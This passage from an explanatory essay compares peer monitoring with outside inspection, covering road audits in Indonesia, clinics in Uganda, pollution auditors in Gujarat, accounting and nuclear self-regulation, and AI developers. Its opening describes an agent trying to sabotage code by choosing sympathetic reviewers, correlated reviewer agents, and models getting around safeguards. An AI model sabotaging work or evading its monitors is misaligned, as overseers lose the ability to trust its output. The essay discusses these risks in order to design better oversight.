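Security flaws are also unusually easy to judge. An arbiter can often run the proposed attack and see whether it works, much as anyone with the grader could confirm prover-rho's complaint. An arbiter deciding whether an agent meant to deceive its user has no such test and must rely more on the reviewers' opinions, which may be less independent than their number suggests.

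Anthropic found that agents running on the same model often make the same choices. In one experiment, 18 of 30 agents starting to build a game independently gave their code branch the same name. In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". If 45 such agents approve a piece of work, the arbiter may learn little more than it would from two or three.

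When reviewers discuss their work, they can also overlook a problem that only one of them has noticed. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as which candidate to hire. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, while the facts that only one agent knew favoured the right one. A single agent given all the facts chose correctly nearly every time. Groups running on Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups running on the other models. Some agents didn't mention what they alone knew, or didn't press the point once the others agreed.

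Agents can also trust a bad source for too long. In another test, an agent had to choose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. The reports overlapped, so the agent could identify the liar by comparing them, but nobody had warned it that a scout might be unreliable. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%.

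These results suggest some rules for an arbiter. Each reviewer should send it a verdict and the supporting evidence before seeing anyone else's, so that a lone objection reaches it intact. The arbiter should check that evidence against the original records instead of counting votes. The agent under review shouldn't choose its reviewers, because an agent trying to sabotage the code would look for sympathetic ones. The arbiter should also run on a different model from the reviewers, though the studies of shared mistakes suggest that this will help less as models improve.

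A developer can test the whole arrangement by slipping in some findings it knows are true and some it knows are false. It should record the reviewers' verdicts as well as the arbiter's. If the reviewers were right and the arbiter overruled them, the developer needs a better arbiter. But if the reviewers and the arbiter all accepted the same false finding, another arbiter running on the same model would probably accept it too.

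## Where peers and outside inspectors have both been tried, which worked better?

Peer monitoring and outside inspection are hard to compare because they usually operate in different places. In Indonesia, the economist Benjamin Olken tried both at the same time on village road projects. Government audits reduced theft substantially, while bringing more villagers to the meetings that checked the accounts made little difference on average.

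### Village roads in Indonesia

In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) studied 608 villages in Java, each about to surface a dirt road with sand, rocks and gravel. A national programme gave a typical village about $8,800 for this, more than its usual annual budget. An elected team of villagers bought the materials, hired workers and built the road. The money came in three instalments, and the team had to explain its spending at an open village meeting before receiving the second and third. Usually 30 to 50 of the roughly 2,500 adults came, most of them from the village elite.

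A dishonest team could agree with a supplier to inflate the receipts and share the difference. It could also ask neighbours to work for nothing, as Javanese villagers often do on public projects, and then bill the programme for their wages.

Before construction began, Olken's staff told a randomly chosen group of villages that the government's audit agency would certainly audit them. The other villages had about a 4% chance of an audit. The auditors would check the accounts, inspect the road and read their findings aloud at a village meeting. Olken assigned audits to whole subdistricts because officials who heard that auditors were coming to a neighboring village might have behaved better too.

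Olken separately tested whether villagers could do the monitoring. In a third of the villages, his team gave out 300 or 500 written invitations to each meeting. Javanese villagers think it rude to attend without one, and the village head normally decides who gets one, so he can fill the meeting with his supporters. In another third, the team attached an anonymous comment form to each invitation. Villagers returned the forms in a sealed box, and one of Olken's staff read out a summary at the meeting.

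To find out how much money had gone missing, engineers dug ten holes in each finished road, each 40 centimetres square, and measured the layers of sand, rock and gravel. Surveyors collected local prices and asked workers what the project had paid them. Some sand always blows off the trucks, so the researchers also built four short test roads, where nobody stole anything, to learn how much material normally disappears. Olken then calculated

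$$\text{missing} = \ln(\text{reported cost}) - \ln(\text{estimated cost})$$

which is roughly the share of the money that nobody could account for. In villages without a promised audit it averaged 0.277, which corresponds to a road worth about $76 for every $100 the village claimed to have spent. In audited villages it averaged 0.192, or about $83 for every $100.

The table gives Olken's main results as percentages. The estimated effects adjust for the other treatments, so they can differ slightly from the difference between the two averages.

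| What Olken added | What he measured | Missing without it | Missing with it | Estimated effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain audit | Whole road | 27.7 | 19.2 | −8.5 |
| Invitations | Whole road | 25.2 | 23.0 | −2.1 |
| Invitations and comment forms | Whole road | 25.2 | 22.8 | −2.2 |
| Invitations | Wages only | 36.9 | 18.0 | −18.7 |
| Invitations | Materials only | 20.9 | 22.1 | +1.4 |

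The size of the audit effect is somewhat uncertain. Most estimates are close to eight points, but one way of analysing the data gives only 4.8. The threat of an audit seems to have produced the effect, because the engineers measured the roads before the final audits, and villages that had already received an early audit did no better than villages still waiting for one.

The invitations raised attendance at the meetings by about 40%, but their effect on the total amount of missing money was too small to distinguish from zero. They did reduce the theft of wages. A worker who learns that the team billed for his unpaid work can demand the money, whereas missing gravel makes the road slightly worse for everybody, so each villager can leave it to the others to complain.

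Olken thinks another explanation, that villagers could see wage theft more easily, is less likely. Villagers' suspicions of corruption were almost unrelated to how much wage money was missing, and invitations reduced wage theft less where more of the workers came from other villages and so couldn't attend. He treats this evidence as only suggestive, since villages that hire outsiders may differ in other ways.

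Comment forms reduced the amount of missing money only when they bypassed the people in charge. When schoolchildren took the forms home, missing money fell by between five and nine percentage points. When neighbourhood heads handed them out, it didn't fall. Those completed forms were more favourable, presumably because the heads had given them to people who would say nice things.

Even when villagers raised a problem, little usually happened. Serious responses, such as replacing a supplier or demanding the money back, occurred at only 3% of meetings. Comment forms made such responses more common, perhaps because they showed people at the meeting that others agreed with them.

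The auditors had their own weaknesses. About a fifth of the money was still missing in villages that knew an audit was coming. The auditors found some fault in 90% of villages, but it was mostly poor paperwork, such as missing receipts, which is suspicious without being proof of theft. Officials also seem to have switched to a kind of favouritism that the auditors didn't check. In audited villages, relatives of the project's head were 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road. (They may have been better workers, but Olken found some evidence that these jobs were favours.)

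Audits worked best where villagers could soon vote out the village head over what the auditors found. If he faced an election within two years, Olken estimates that an audit reduced missing money to about 6%.

An audit cost about $335 per village and reduced theft by about $468, which favours auditing even without counting the benefit of a longer-lasting road. But Olken tested only one round of audits. Auditors who return every year may become friendly with village officials or start accepting bribes, so he suggests rotating them.

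Olken had assigned invitations and audits independently, so nearly half the villages that received invitations were also expecting an auditor. In *Monitoring Corruption*, a later working paper that builds on his experiment, Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020) report that participation greatly reduced missing money in villages without an audit but had no effect in villages with one. They argue that a credible audit can discourage villagers from taking part.

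If invitations reduced missing money by 5 points in the unaudited villages, which were 53% of the total, and by nothing in the rest, the average reduction would be about 2.7 points. That is close to what Olken found, so the pattern is at least plausible. But researchers who divide up an old experiment in new ways can find patterns that are due to chance. Olken saw some sign that invitations in audited villages shifted theft from wages to materials, though the difference was usually not statistically significant.

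If Gonzalez and colleagues are right, neighbours can do part of an auditor's job when no audit is planned. We can't tell from either analysis what would happen without any outside oversight, because even the unaudited villages had programme supervisors, a complaints office and a small chance of an audit.

### Clinics in Uganda

An earlier experiment in Uganda had seemed to show that local people could make a large difference. *Power to the People* (Björkman and Svensson, 2009) studied a programme in which local organisations held two rounds of village meetings, where they told residents how their clinic was performing and encouraged them to hold its staff to account. A year later, residents were more involved in monitoring the clinics. Care had improved, more people used the clinics, infants weighed more and fewer young children died.

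Donato and Garcia Mosqueira reanalysed the study in *Information Improves Provider Behaviour* (2018). They confirmed that health workers had changed their behaviour and that people used the clinics differently, but qualified the programme's other results. This early Ugandan research was also fairly small. J-PAL's *Community-Based Monitoring of Primary Healthcare Providers in Uganda* lists two randomised evaluations covering 75 rural clinics in total.

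Raffler, Posner and Parkerson (2026), in *Can Citizen Pressure Be Induced to Improve Public Service Provision?*, copied the programme as closely as they could in a larger trial. Their main comparison covered 187 health centres and 7,288 households. Organisers gave residents and staff a report card that compared the local health centre with others in the district. They helped each group draw up a plan, then brought both groups together to agree what each would do. About 100 people came to a typical community meeting, and organisers returned every six months to check on progress.

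After 20 months, residents were monitoring the health centres no more closely than before. The trial was large enough to rule out all but a very small increase. The researchers also found no effect on how much people used the centres, on children's health or on child mortality.

Health workers did behave slightly better. Patients were a little more likely to have privacy and a clear explanation of their diagnosis, and health centres were 5.9 percentage points less likely to have run out of important drugs. Overall, the quality of care rose by only 0.07 standard deviations. Since patients hadn't put any more pressure on staff, the staff were probably responding to the programme itself.

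Some of the health workers may have been responding to their superiors. Care improved nearly twice as much where local government officials chose to attend the meetings, and these officials, unlike patients, can discipline health workers. But the officials may have preferred to attend in places that were already improving, so this is only weak evidence that pressure from above worked better.

Patients also have trouble recognising misconduct. If a health centre has no malaria drugs, the nurse may have sold them privately or the government may never have delivered them. Patients couldn't tell from the report card which had happened, and a nurse could always blame the government. Most residents may not have seen the report card anyway, since eight months later fewer than 20% of households in the treated villages had heard of the meetings.

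Raffler and colleagues suggest that the two trials got such different results partly because Ugandans were in worse health during the first. When Björkman and Svensson's programme began in 2004, about 117 in every 1,000 Ugandan children died before the age of five. By 2014, when the later programme began, this had fallen to 59. The later programme did reduce child mortality in the areas where it was highest at the start, so simple improvements may save more lives where care is very poor.

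This doesn't explain why residents put more pressure on staff in the first trial than in the second. Raffler and colleagues compared their trial with similar ones in other countries. In five places where researchers had measured such pressure, only Björkman and Svensson's programme increased it. The newer trial is probably the better guide for a country with health services like Uganda's today. It gives little reason to expect patients who have no power over staff to improve care much.

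Villagers and patients are not quite peers of the people they watch, so these trials are less useful for understanding Ana and Martin's situation as a whole than for predicting what happens after Ana notices something. She might understand Martin's spreadsheet far better than a patient understands a drug shortage. But she has no more power over him than the patients had over the nurses, and she may gain as little from getting an error corrected as a villager gains from one more truckload of gravel.

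### Auditors who depend on the people they audit

In the Indian state of Gujarat, outside auditors did not guarantee honest monitoring, even under rules that looked strict. The law required highly polluting plants to have an auditor visit three times a year, measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. An audit firm could not work for the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could withdraw the licence of an auditor who filed false reports.

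But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees, which for most of them was less than the measurements and laboratory analysis should have cost. People in the industry said a plant could buy a report for as little as 10,000 rupees, or roughly $200. Some auditors were evidently not measuring anything. The regulator thought the reports were useless and barely read them.

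*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a different arrangement with the regulator's help. From all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions, the researchers randomly chose half for a two-year reform. They assigned an auditor to each of these plants at random, so a plant could no longer choose its own. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover proper measurements and leave a modest profit. Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat some of the measurements, and in the second year the auditors' pay depended on their accuracy.

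Under the old arrangement, 29% of audits falsely reported that a plant's pollution was within the legal limit. Many of the readings were just below the limit, which would look less suspicious than very low ones. The reform reduced these false reports by 80%.

Accurate reports were useful because the regulator could act on them. Plants cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants cut theirs most, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far over the limit.

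Some auditors worked for both reformed and ordinary plants during the trial. Duflo and colleagues found the same improvement when they compared each of these auditors' reports across the two kinds of plant. The same auditors told the truth more often when the plant could no longer sack them for it, so the reform did not just replace dishonest auditors with honest ones.

Repeating the measurements does much the same job as Rahman's planted offences, because the auditor can't tell which readings somebody will check. The engineers repeated about one in five. If an auditor invented ten readings and each had an independent 20% chance of a repeat visit, the chance of escaping every check would be

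$$0.8^{10} \approx 0.11$$

or about one in nine. Pollution changes from day to day, so a single mismatch proves little, but a long run of mismatches in the plant's favour is hard to explain innocently.

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Accuracy seems to have improved further once it affected auditors' pay, though that comparison wasn't randomised. A regulator that copied only the random assignment might not get the same improvement, because an auditor with a guaranteed fee and no fear of being rechecked could invent the numbers without making the visit.

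### Accountants who inspected one another

American companies choose and pay their own auditors. Until 2002, the main check on those auditors was a programme in which accounting firms inspected one another. In its best-known review, around the time of Enron's collapse, Deloitte examined Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, and passed it.

That result looks absurd in hindsight, but it could have happened without a corrupt bargain. Reviews tested a firm's quality control system, so a firm could pass and still have carried out a disastrous audit. The large firms did have a reason to go easy on one another, but one famous case isn't enough to show how much that mattered.

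Studies of many firms are more favourable to peer reviewers. Hilary and Lennox (2005), in *The Credibility of Self-Regulation*, found that accounting firms tended to gain clients after a clean review and lose them after a critical one, so companies choosing an auditor apparently considered the reviews informative. Casterella and colleagues (2009), in *Is Self-Regulated Peer Review Effective at Signaling Audit Quality?*, compared reviews with insurance records and found that firms whose reviewers had reported weaknesses were more likely to face claims over failed audits.

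The second result is more persuasive, because clients might react to a bad review whether or not it is right. But those insurance records came from smaller firms. A small firm may have little stake in what happens to the firm it inspects, whereas the largest firms competed for the same clients and shared a reputation. So peer review may have worked reasonably well for most accounting firms but badly for the few that audited most of the largest companies.

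In 2002 Congress put the auditors of public companies under an outside body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which decides who may audit these companies and investigates and fines auditors. Duflo and colleagues note that three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission had wanted companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress did not require this. The reform also left in place the conflict of interest that the Gujarat trial dealt with.

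Lennox and Pittman argue in *Auditing the Auditors* (2010) that the public learned less from the new inspections. The old reviewers had published an overall opinion of each firm. The PCAOB's public reports describe faults in particular audits but give no overall opinion, and the PCAOB keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality control secret if the firm fixes the problems in time. Lennox and Pittman found that clients no longer seemed to respond to the reports when choosing an auditor.

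Inspections can improve a firm's work even if the public learns little from them. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, studied auditors of foreign companies that sold shares in the United States, comparing those in countries that let American inspectors in with those in countries that didn't. Auditors who were open to inspection more often warned that a client might fail and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients showed fewer signs of manipulating their profits.

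Countries that admit foreign inspectors may have better auditors for other reasons, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised trial. But it is what we would expect if auditors take more care when someone who can punish them may look at their files. The obvious improvement would be to combine the two systems by having an outside inspector with legal powers publish the kind of overall verdict that clients once found informative.

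### Nuclear plants and chemical companies

Some industries have had better results from inspecting themselves. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, American operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its inspection teams include engineers on loan from other operators, who know how a control room should run. INPO rates each plant, and chief executives learn how their plants compare with the others.

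*Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) attributes much of INPO's influence to every operator's fear that another serious accident anywhere in the country might turn the public against all of them. A badly run plant was therefore a threat to its rivals, who had good reason to want it found and fixed. This shared risk had the same effect as joint liability in a group of borrowers, except that no lender had to impose it.

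Shared fear was not always enough to make peer oversight work. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but its owner did not make the necessary changes. The federal regulator then discovered that operators had been sleeping on duty and shut the plant down. After that, INPO took its complaints to the owner's board, and senior managers left. The owner had been able to ignore its peers' criticism until the regulator closed the plant.

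The inspections carried more weight because a poor rating could raise a plant's insurance premiums. American plants became safer in the following years, but the regulator also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, so INPO doesn't deserve all the credit.

Chemical companies had a similar reason to police one another. In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. The industry responded with Responsible Care, a programme whose members promised to follow common principles on safety and pollution. In its early years, the American programme had no independent inspections and no serious penalty for members that broke their promises.

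King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared American chemical companies that had joined the industry's Responsible Care program with those that had not. Companies that polluted more than was usual in their line of business were more likely to be members, and members reduced their pollution more slowly than nonmembers. The worst polluters may have joined because membership made them look responsible without obliging them to change much.

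Companies chose whether to join, so the programme may not have caused the slower progress. Even so, a programme that worked well should have led to faster progress. Both industries had suffered a disaster, and companies in both knew that one company's failure could hurt the rest. The nuclear operators also inspected one another's plants, and their inspectors had the backing of a regulator that could shut a plant down.

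Nuclear operators were also few, ran similar equipment and mostly did not compete for customers, so they had little to lose by sharing what they knew. Chemical companies were more numerous and more varied, and many were direct rivals. Another industry may find INPO's inspections easier to copy than the circumstances that made nuclear operators cooperate.

### AI developers

AI developers have tried peer review on a small scale. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran safety tests on models the other had already released, and published the results. Anthropic reported that some of OpenAI's general-purpose models were too willing to help with harmful requests. OpenAI reported that Anthropic's models often declined to answer factual questions when they were unsure, and that they were worse than OpenAI's reasoning models at resisting some attempts to get around their safeguards.

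A rival laboratory has the expertise to design difficult tests, and it may notice problems that a developer has stopped looking for. But this exercise was closer to journal review than to an inspection. Each company tested the other's finished product with some safeguards relaxed, but could not search the other's training records or internal messages. Neither could order the other to fix anything or delay a release. Participation was voluntary, so a company with something serious to hide could have declined.

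Rivals also have mixed motives. A harsh report might win customers from a competitor, while a gentle one might earn a gentle report in return. One published exchange between two companies is too little evidence to tell whether either motive affected the results. If developers start to review each other regularly, they could copy Gujarat by drawing the reviewer at random from several laboratories and having a separate team repeat a sample of the tests.

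By the autumn of 2026, developers were promising to let in outsiders as well. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that independent evaluators work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to this, and the news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman had pledged to match it. Later in September, six technology companies signed an accord with President Trump that includes an external auditor for each. According to NDTV Profit, the accord is voluntary and has no legal force.

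An evaluator inside the company could see much more than a rival who tests a released model. METR had that kind of access after the attack on Hugging Face, but only with OpenAI's agreement and within limits OpenAI set. An evaluator who wants to be invited back may be reluctant to publish bad news, just as auditors in Gujarat were reluctant to fail the clients who paid them.

Current laws only partly provide for independent outside oversight. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they use outsiders to assess catastrophic risks, but it does not require an independent audit. The EU's AI Act is stronger. It lets the European Commission's AI Office demand information from developers of general-purpose models and evaluate those models, either directly or through independent experts it appoints, and the Commission can impose fines. The office can appoint these experts without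 the developer's approval, and voluntary commitments are least likely to reproduce this part of the Gujarat reform.
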